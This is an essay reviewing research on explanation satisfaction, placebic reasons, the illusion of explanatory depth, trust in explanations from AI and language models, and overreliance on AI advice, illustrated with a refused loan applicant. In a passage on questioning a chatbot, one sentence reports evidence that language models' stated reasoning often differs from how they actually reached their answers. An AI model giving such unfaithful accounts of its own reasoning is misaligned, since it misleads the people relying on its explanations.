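Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, use an analogy with food to compare two accounts of what the feeling of satisfaction does. On the first, aligned motivation, people feel satisfied when an explanation teaches them something useful, just as they might most enjoy the food that is best for them. On the second, brute motivation, the feeling rewards people for seeking explanations, whichever ones they happen to like. Similarly, taste might have little to do with nutrition, but people who enjoy eating would eat more and so get what they need anyway. Brute motivation differs from a desire for closure, but both allow people to feel satisfied without learning.

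In the first study, 184 Americans read answers from a children's fact book to questions such as why some stars explode. People were more satisfied with an answer if they thought it had taught them something new, contained something to learn, or would be useful later. In the second study, 396 people each read one textbook explanation. Again, people were more satisfied the more they thought they had learned and the more useful the explanation seemed.

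The people in the second study also took a multiple-choice test on what they had read. Their scores were unrelated to how satisfied they were or how much they thought they had learned. The test was crude, with only four questions, and some people may have known the answers already. In a third study, 320 people also wrote down what they could remember. Those who remembered an explanation better had been more satisfied with it, but the relation was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). In a fourth study, with 525 people, the relation was even weaker and appeared only for good explanations.

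The fourth study included bad explanations, such as circular ones. People found the good explanations more satisfying by nearly half a standard deviation, so they do not accept just anything that looks like an answer. The researchers also added irrelevant details to some explanations, such as the brain regions involved in a psychological effect. Experts had confirmed that these details explained nothing further, but the details still raised satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation, without improving memory. People's belief that they had learned something relevant accounted for the whole increase, although Liquin and Lombrozo call this kind of analysis tentative.

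A name can have a similar effect. Liquin and Lombrozo cite research in which people preferred reading that Randy has "Depathapy", an invented condition that consists of imitating and obeying others, to reading only that he tends to do these things. *Tautological formal explanations* reports that people in Russia and Chile found tautologies with a label more satisfying than plain tautologies, but less satisfying than proper explanations. Similarly, the applicant might feel better informed if the bank told her she was in "risk tier 3", even if tier 3 just means the people it refuses. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that such details may be useful as placeholders, because they show people where to look for a fuller explanation. The applicant could at least ask what puts people in tier 3.

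### The sham assessment

These correlations don't show whether the impression of learning causes satisfaction. In their fifth study, Liquin and Lombrozo therefore tried to change that impression without changing the explanations. They gave 101 people a sham test of which kinds of explanation they learned from best. Everyone then read ten explanations, five randomly labelled "high learning" and five "low learning".

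People were about a quarter of a standard deviation more satisfied with the explanations labelled "high". The labels did not affect their answers to an unrelated question about how much each explanation reminded them of a film or television programme. This suggests that they weren't just giving higher numbers whenever they saw the word "high".

The effect also ran the other way. Another 103 people took an assessment that claimed to predict their satisfaction, and they thought they had learned more from explanations labelled "high satisfaction". Feeling informed and feeling satisfied may strengthen each other, or people may hardly distinguish them. Participants may also have wanted their ratings to be consistent. Those in the first group rated their learning just before their satisfaction, and someone who has just claimed to have learned a lot may be reluctant to call the explanation unsatisfying.

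Liquin and Lombrozo call their conclusion "imperfectly aligned motivation". Satisfaction draws people towards explanations that seem to teach them something, so it helps them learn only when that impression is correct. They argue that this may still work well in the long run. Someone who insisted on learning something from every explanation might abandon a science that takes years to master. Similarly, a learning program that always chooses the best option it has found so far may never discover a better one. Liquin and Lombrozo admit that this argument is speculative, and that people in an echo chamber could be exploited with false information that feels like learning. Even if they are right about the long run, a benefit that builds up over thousands of explanations is little help to the applicant, who gets one letter and has to act on it.

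### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also feel that they understand something before anyone has explained it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
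3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was greater for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities, so it is not just general overconfidence.

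One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. People can close a zip without needing to know what holds the teeth together. When they try to explain it, they notice what they don't know. They may also become more modest about what they know in general, since *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated thing exposes the illusion too.

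If the applicant has had a credit card for years, she may believe she knows how credit scores work and not ask the bank anything. If she tried to calculate her own score, she would probably discover that she doesn't know. People who rate their understanding lower after failing to explain something evidently care whether their sense of understanding is accurate, but they had no reason to check it earlier. The illusion therefore fits the learning view better than it may seem to. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that search engines and AI could make the illusion worse, because people may think they know whatever they can easily look up.

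### Empty reasons at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from a university library in New York. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes how an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard "because I'm in a rush", and others "because I have to make copies". The last is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, since everyone uses a photocopier to make copies.

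The experimenter always said how many pages there were, either 5 or 20. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

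The empty reason worked better than no reason for the small favour, but not for the large one. The usual moral, that people will do what you ask if you say "because", whatever comes next, is based only on the small favour. Langer and colleagues had predicted this difference, because they thought people grant small favours out of habit, as long as the request sounds normal, but start to think about the reason when the favour will inconvenience them. A refused loan is much more like the large favour, so the applicant will probably think about the reason too.

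The study was too small to support even this more careful conclusion. For the large favour, the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that, across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily produce such a difference. The effect was 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, but with a standard error of 19 points, so we can't be confident that the size of the favour mattered either.

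Gelman looked for replications and found only a partial one, by Valerie Folkes. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports four studies using the same method. In the first, 82 people at photocopiers were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they must have taken in the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. But Folkes used different wordings, and Langer and her colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindless.

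The photocopier study is also only indirect evidence about what makes an explanation satisfying. The people in the library had not asked for an explanation, and the researchers recorded whether they let a stranger go first, not whether they felt they understood why the stranger needed to. Some may have agreed just to avoid an argument.

### Empty reasons from an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison with a machine in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch despite her dislike.

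Ten people received no explanations, and ten received placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned how certain the app was of its recommendation, and that it used the mother's details to calculate how many calories and nutrients she needed.

| Number of people, out of 10, who | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
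|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data and reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

This study is more relevant than the photocopier study because Eiband and colleagues asked people whether they felt they understood. Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations said they did, though they had learned almost nothing about how the app worked. Real explanations did have one advantage, as six people strongly agreed that these explanations made the algorithm easier to understand, compared with two for the placebic ones.

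Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, so these figures are only suggestive. The placebic explanations also had some content. One told people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which gives an empty reason but still claims that the meal would work best. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim.

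Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones, and not only with no explanation. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether people are reacting to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Eiband and colleagues also point out that choosing lunch carries little risk, and that empty reasons might work less well for medical decisions.

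### Longer and more fluent answers from language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, right or wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

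In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. But when the explanations sounded uncertain about answers the model had given a low probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people paid attention to the content, although they also treated length as a sign of quality.

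The study's models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are far out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people's confidence in them is more often justified, but a long explanation of a wrong answer could still mislead readers.

Two newer studies also suggest that people judge answers partly by how they are presented. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before replying. Many put more trust in the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's solution most accurately when it came without an explanation. People who didn't know how to solve it needed an explanation more but were less able to check one, and for them a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful of the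 explanations tested.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a better outcome. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29 per cent and their confidence by about 25 per cent, so extra confidence can be justified. However, people who follow a model that is usually right will do better even if they don't understand its reasoning. To test whether the explanations informed the volunteers, researchers would have to include some wrong explanations and see whether people rejected them.

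### An experiment to separate the two views

On balance, the evidence favours a weak form of the learning view, in which explanations satisfy people when they seem to teach them something. People are quite easily fooled about whether they have learned something, but the content still matters to them. Liquin and Lombrozo's second study also found that the more satisfied people were with an explanation, the more curious they were about follow-up questions, especially related ones. This fits the learning view better, because we would expect the opposite if satisfaction were mainly relief at being able to stop thinking.

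But the participants in that study had little reason to want closure. They were reading about subjects such as the seasons, without a deadline or a noisy printer to make them want an answer quickly. Kruglanski's theory also doesn't predict that people who want closure will accept a circular answer, since even they need some evidence. A fair test has to use believable answers and make some participants impatient for one.

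Suppose volunteers apply for loans at a simulated bank, and all have the applicant's record. They don't know the bank's rules, and they start with the same four possible explanations for a refusal. The bank tells half of them by letter that their savings were fine and the missed payment counted against them, but that it is still checking whether that was enough by itself for a refusal. This rules out two of the four explanations and leaves the question open. The bank tells the other half by letter that the refusal is final because they are in risk tier 3. This sounds complete but rules out none of the explanations. In each half, some people read their letter in a quiet room and others read it next to a noisy printer.

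If satisfaction depends on learning, people should prefer the first letter wherever they read it, but if it depends on closure, they should prefer the second, and more strongly when the printer is on. Some people might prefer the second letter only because they wrongly think it taught them something. To check for this, the researchers could have half the readers of each letter predict the bank's decisions about several other applicants and see how well they did before rating their satisfaction. If readers of the tier 3 letter were still more satisfied than the other readers after finding that they could predict almost nothing, they probably wanted an answer more than understanding.

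## Whether people ask more of machines than of human decision-makers

If people need to understand decisions regardless of who makes them, someone refused a loan should want the same explanation from a loan officer as from a scoring program. Several experiments suggest that people ask more of the program. But this may be because they mistakenly think they already understand the officer. Their need for an explanation would then be the same in both cases, but they would feel it only when a machine decides.

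### The illusion of understanding human experts

Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, describes three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. In the first, people read about one of three decisions: whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. Some read that a human expert would decide, and others that an algorithm would. For all three decisions, people thought they understood the expert's process better than the algorithm's.

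Another group rated their understanding only after they had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide. Rozenblit and Keil had used the same method to expose the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell for both, but further for the expert, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared. People evidently knew less about how a judge assesses a defendant than they had thought.

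Bonezzi and colleagues propose that people project their own thinking onto other people more than onto algorithms. If so, people should feel they understand an expert better when the expert's task seems like one they could do themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that non-experts can easily judge whether a defendant will reoffend. These participants felt they understood the human expert better, but they did not feel they understood the algorithm better. In the third, participants who thought about how they differed from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less well. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

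The applicant may likewise assume that a loan officer reasons as she would. She would hesitate to lend money to someone who forgets payments, so she might think the officer's refusal needs no explanation, even if he refused her because he disliked her accent.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same illusion in medicine, in five experiments with 2,699 people. In one, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer. After they tried to explain the process, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm.

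The illusion also made people less willing to use the algorithm. In two of the experiments, the researchers briefly explained to some participants how the doctor or the algorithm works, for example that the algorithm compares a photo of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. In one experiment, people who got no explanation were about 0.6 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, and the explanation removed this gap. In the other, it only reduced the gap from about 1.1 points to 0.6. People given the explanation felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor, so some of their reluctance must have had another cause.

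Cadario and colleagues also advertised a skin cancer app on Google. About 6.4 per cent of people clicked when the advert said that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, but 3.3 per cent clicked when it said only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles. People could learn little from the extra words, so the words probably worked by giving them a sense of understanding, or just by making the app sound more credible.

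These results are compatible with a need to feel that one understands, which people can satisfy by imagining how another person thinks. They are harder to reconcile with a need for actual understanding, because people would then have good reason to question doctors and judges too. But people who rate their understanding of an algorithm's decision as low may not care enough to want an explanation.

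### Rejection letters from people and from AI

In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) compared how much difference an explanation makes when a person decides and when a machine does. They asked 921 people to imagine that a company had rejected them for a job as a senior marketing manager, after an unpleasant interview with overly personal questions. Half read that a human recruiter had interviewed them and chosen the best candidates, and half that an AI chat program had. Some of the rejection letters explained that the successful candidates had at least 15 years' experience in the field and had worked in senior management.

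| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI, no explanation | AI, explanation | Human, no explanation | Human, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Personal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |

Malin and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help the human recruiter more, because people's dislike of algorithms would weaken the effect of an explanation from AI. Instead, explanations helped the AI recruiter more on perceived fairness of the outcome and personal treatment. The difference for the fairness of the process also favored AI, but was not statistically significant.

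We would expect this if people supply a human recruiter's reasons for themselves. However, the letter may also have reassured people that the AI had considered relevant experience at all, which they didn't doubt of the human recruiter. In that case, they wanted evidence that the AI was competent more than they wanted to understand its decision.

People may also care whether a machine reasons as they would. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The other two described their reasoning accurately, but the second's reasoning could feel foreign to people, while designers had modelled the third's on how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem. A clear majority preferred the humanlike AI in 5 of 16 areas, including bail decisions and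 the allocation of medical resources. People were least likely to have a preference for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

These people therefore wanted more than an accurate account of the decision. But the descriptions were hardly neutral, since few people would object to reasoning described as thoughtful and informed. A fairer comparison would have described the unfamiliar reasoning as equally careful.

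### Accuracy or an explanation

Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 people how important it was to be able to explain AI systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but even at 90 per cent they averaged at least 3.7 out of 5. In an earlier study, ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person. If people relied on a human decision-maker to make a decision understandable, we would expect them to want less explanation from an AI that only gives advice.

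The finding that people favour accuracy over explainability when they have to choose, especially when stakes are high and resources scarce, comes from two studies with 112 and 1,344 people. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they placed it about a quarter of a standard deviation towards accuracy. But in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, each factor had an effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Scarcity had no significant effect in a further experiment, which did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary. The evidence for a general preference for accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that this preference depends on stakes and scarcity.

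People who had much longer to think about the question gave a more complicated answer. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The jurors spent five days listening to experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems.

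| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | Almost no explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Stakes alone can't account for these votes, because both a stroke and a criminal case can ruin a life. Some jurors compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors who favoured explanations said that these help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find and correct. Both reasons apply to the refused applicant, who can change her record and may suspect that the bank treated her unfairly. The votes therefore fit the views based on control and fair treatment better than the view that people need to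 understand every important decision.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a British survey by the Alan Turing Institute, seems to contradict the preference for accuracy. Only 10 per cent of people said that making the most accurate decision was more important than explaining it. Another 26 per cent thought AI decisions should sometimes be explained even if that made them less accurate, and 22 per cent thought they always should be. The largest group, 31 per cent, said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

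Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. A juror who wanted accuracy in hospitals and explanations in court would have had to choose "sometimes" in the survey, which counts as favouring explanations. People could also avoid the trade-off by choosing to leave decisions to humans. That option rested on the assumption that humans can explain their decisions, which Bonezzi's experiments give some reason to doubt. Nussberger and colleagues' questions may have been biased towards accuracy instead. The researchers defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", and they acknowledge that this word may have made it more attractive.

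### Who wants explanations from AI

In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) tested whether some people want explanations more than others. They expected people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) to want more explanations, because they could think them through more easily. In an online test, 215 people in Germany memorised the positions of three to six numbers in a grid of nine boxes and answered four questions about Intellect, a personality trait that reflects how people see their own mental abilities.

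Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand three AI systems. One checked skin for cancer, one chose the posts in a social media feed, and one set the price of car insurance. Participants generally cared more about understanding the cancer and insurance systems than the social media one. Those who rated themselves higher on Intellect cared slightly more about understanding the insurance system, but not the other two. Working memory was unrelated to the ratings.

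People who gave one system a high rating also tended to give the others high ratings. This may reflect a need for explanations that is a stable trait, or some people may just choose high numbers. The study measured only one personality trait, intellect, although the need for cognitive closure and the need for cognition are more obvious candidates.

### Whether a higher standard for machines is fair

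If people do ask more of machines, they may be right to, but Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this is often a mistake. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons may not reveal how he reached it. He may have made up his mind in the first few seconds because the applicant looked untidy, and invented a better reason afterwards. We accept his explanation anyway, because for practical purposes we only need to know his beliefs and aims.

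A House of Lords committee said in a 2018 report that AI with a substantial impact on people's lives should not be used unless it can fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that no human can meet this standard, and that imposing it on machines could keep more accurate systems out of medicine, law and finance. They support a right to an explanation, but think machines should give the kind of explanation that people give one another.

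An experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues shows how unreliable human explanations can be. The researchers asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the picture they had rejected. Most people did not notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) accepts this evidence but replies that the reasons people give also influence what they do next. An officer who tells the applicant that he refused her because of the missed payment commits himself to that reason. If she shows him that the bank recorded the payment wrongly, he will feel some pressure to change his mind, even if the payment was not his original reason. Many AI explanations come from a second program that approximates the one making the decision, and nothing ensures that the deciding program behaves as the explanation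 implies. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than machines.

The applicant can also ask the officer further questions. She can question a chatbot too, but Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning reported by language models often differs from the process that produced their answers. However, the bank can rerun its scoring program without the missed payment and see exactly what changes, which it can't do with an officer, who will remember the first decision.

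Hill replies differently in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, arguing that human decision-making is opaque in much the same way from one person to the next, and that we have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems differ more from one another, change faster and may make mistakes that no person would, such as discriminating in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill adds that we should be just as wary of a new kind of human who was equally unpredictable.

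Hill's argument supports a higher standard for unpredictable decision-makers, whether or not they are machines. It gives good reason to demand more of systems that learn complicated rules from data, but not of the applicant's bank, because a program that always subtracts 40 points for a missed payment is more predictable than any officer.

Machines can also make the same mistake on a much larger scale. An unfair program can harm every customer of the bank, not just those who deal with one officer, and none of them can ask for a different decision-maker. This justifies closer scrutiny of the program, but not necessarily more explanation for each applicant. An applicant can't tell from her own letter whether the bank refuses too many people like her, but an inspector with the records of thousands of decisions could find out.

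If the higher standard is unfair, society could correct it by asking less of machines, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend, or more of people. Asking less of machines could help officials avoid responsibility. Nussberger and colleagues mention a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers did, and officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" that was in fact a fairly simple formula people had written by hand.

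### Whether familiarity with AI has narrowed the gap

If people feel they understand others because they project their own thinking onto them, they may start doing the same with AI that talks like a person. They would then feel they understood its decisions better, whether or not they did. The best test would be to repeat Bonezzi's experiments with people who use AI every day, but researchers do not seem to have done this yet.

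The closest evidence comes from a second round of the British survey, conducted in November 2024 (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). The first round took place before ChatGPT became widely known. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 8 per cent put accuracy before explanations in the second round, compared with 10 per cent in the first. The share who wanted humans to make the decisions rose from 31 to 37 per cent.

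In the first round, 51 per cent worried that a driverless car's decisions would be harder to understand than a human driver's. In the second, 57 per cent were concerned about the transparency of its decisions. For systems that assess loan applicants, concern about transparency rose from 49 to 54 per cent. So there is no sign that the gap narrowed, and it may have widened.

People have had two more years to get used to AI since then, and these results do not separate daily users from people who rarely use it. In both rounds, older people were more likely than younger people to want humans to decide. Younger people may be more used to AI, but the age groups differ in many other ways. Malin and colleagues' experiment, published in November 2025, still found that people thought an unexplained rejection was less fair when it came from AI.

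## What explanations do to people who act on a machine's advice

Suppose the bank's program only gives advice, and a loan officer makes the decision. The program recommends refusing the applicant and lists its reasons: 40 points off for a missed payment and 30 for a change of job. If the bank recorded the payment wrongly, this explanation could help the officer catch the mistake by showing him which record to check. But it could also make the recommendation look so well founded that he signs the refusal without checking anything.

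Overreliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, so someone who accepts eight out of ten has an overreliance of 80 per cent. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, is underreliance. An explanation that helps people judge the advice should reduce both. If it only makes them more trusting, they will reject good advice less often but accept bad advice more often.

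### Early results

Designers hoped that people would notice bad advice if they could see the bad reasoning behind it. Summarizing the first experiments, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that explanations did not appear to reduce overreliance and might even increase it.

The most useful of these experiments used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. When the AI is much better, people can improve just by accepting everything it recommends, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the explanations helped them judge its advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that in evenly matched tasks, explanations seemed to make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, even when humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than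 they would have without it.

Researchers suggested two causes. People might treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, as some seem to do with placebic explanations. Or they might start from the recommendation and adjust too little.

### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance with cognitive forcing functions, which make people think for themselves before they accept advice. One such function makes people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Participants tried to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by changing its ingredients, with help from a simulated AI. Those who had to think first accepted wrong advice significantly less often than those who simply received explanations.

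However, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also accepted good advice less often. And they performed best with the versions of the system they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert who expects doctors and lawyers to put up with such obstacles more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort. If so, a bank might be able to impose them on its loan officers, but not on customers who use an app to choose a loan.

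People high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most, but they are presumably the people who least need a system to make them think. A loan officer who dislikes hard thinking may just wait for the explanation to appear and then accept it.

### The cost-benefit model

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice, though it may not be a conscious one. People can accept the advice without effort, or they can put effort into checking it or doing the task themselves. They weigh that effort against what they would gain by being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

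Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, and a wrong decision creates 50 minutes of extra work for the officer. If checking catches every mistake, it saves him an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes per recommendation, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than 10 minutes.

| Case | Time needed to check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Long file, no explanation | 15 minutes | Accept the advice |
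| Long file, clear explanation | 3 minutes | Check it |
| Long file, explanation that is hard to follow | 15 minutes | Accept the advice |
| Short file, with or without an explanation | 3 minutes | Check it |

If a wrong decision lost him 100 minutes instead, checking would save 20 minutes on average, so he should check even the long file without an explanation.

The model may explain why earlier experiments found so little benefit. In one type of task, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. The explanation did not make the AI's answer easier to check, so people had no more reason to check it.

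Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation: the AI's path through the maze, either highlighted on the picture or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50).

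The figures below are estimates from a statistical model, not percentages. A positive figure means overreliance was lower in the second condition. The evidence for a difference is clear if the interval excludes zero.

| Maze | Conditions compared | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No explanation, highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | No explanation, highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
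| Large | No explanation, highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written path, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Large | Written path, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Large | Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents per maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These results mostly fit the model. The highlighted path clearly helped in large mazes, where people would otherwise have searched for a long time, but not in small ones, which they could easily solve themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected it to help in medium mazes, but the evidence there was unclear. People accepted wrong advice less often when the path was easier to follow and when a right answer paid more.

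In another experiment, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall. Their average overreliance was 0 per cent. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people do not defer to an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path through a wall proves that the recommendation is wrong. The loan officer can check part of his explanation in the same way. If the program took off 40 points for a payment missed in March, and the bank's own records show that the applicant paid in March, the deduction must be a mistake. But if the payment really was late, he can't tell from the explanation whether a late payment is a good reason to refuse her. On this model, we should expect explanations to expose factual errors much better than they expose bad rules.

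### Recent evidence on accuracy and trust

Across many studies, adding explanations to an AI's advice improves people's decisions very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options. People given an AI's advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the advice alone by only 0.09. If scores are normally distributed, a person with explanations would outscore a person with the advice alone only about 53 times in 100.

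Even this figure may be too high. The benefit was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Average accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and explanations make officers 5 percentage points more likely to accept its advice whether it is right or wrong. The officers will then accept four more correct recommendations and one more wrong one, so their accuracy will rise by three points.

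*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of data, found that explanations made people's reliance more appropriate overall. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without (40 per cent), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, the results should not be taken to show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

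Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But these experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the AI or the type of task. The comparison was also with people who had no AI, so it doesn't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with it did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

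Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a review by Vaccaro's team. They compared people working with an AI to either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it did 0.30 better, though the true effect could be zero because the estimate is so uncertain. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback to any participants, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

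If feedback does matter, lending is a hard case. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and he never learns whether someone he refused would have repaid. He could spend a whole career following mistaken advice to refuse people and see no sign that anything was wrong.

Explainability is also modestly correlated with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. More trust is useful only if the AI deserves it. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* reports that explanations directly reduced how often consulting an AI did harm, but indirectly increased it, because people thought the AI more competent and gave it more of the responsibility, and so relied on it too much.

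It may help to give people evidence they can check instead of an account of the AI's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations to decide said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the evidence said they relied on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubt an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence. Some participants, however, treated logical fallacies in the explanations as a sign that the advice was unreliable.

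### Whether need for cognition makes a difference

Recent studies conflict on whether people who enjoy thinking benefit more from explanations. If they do, a bank could give different explanations to different officers.

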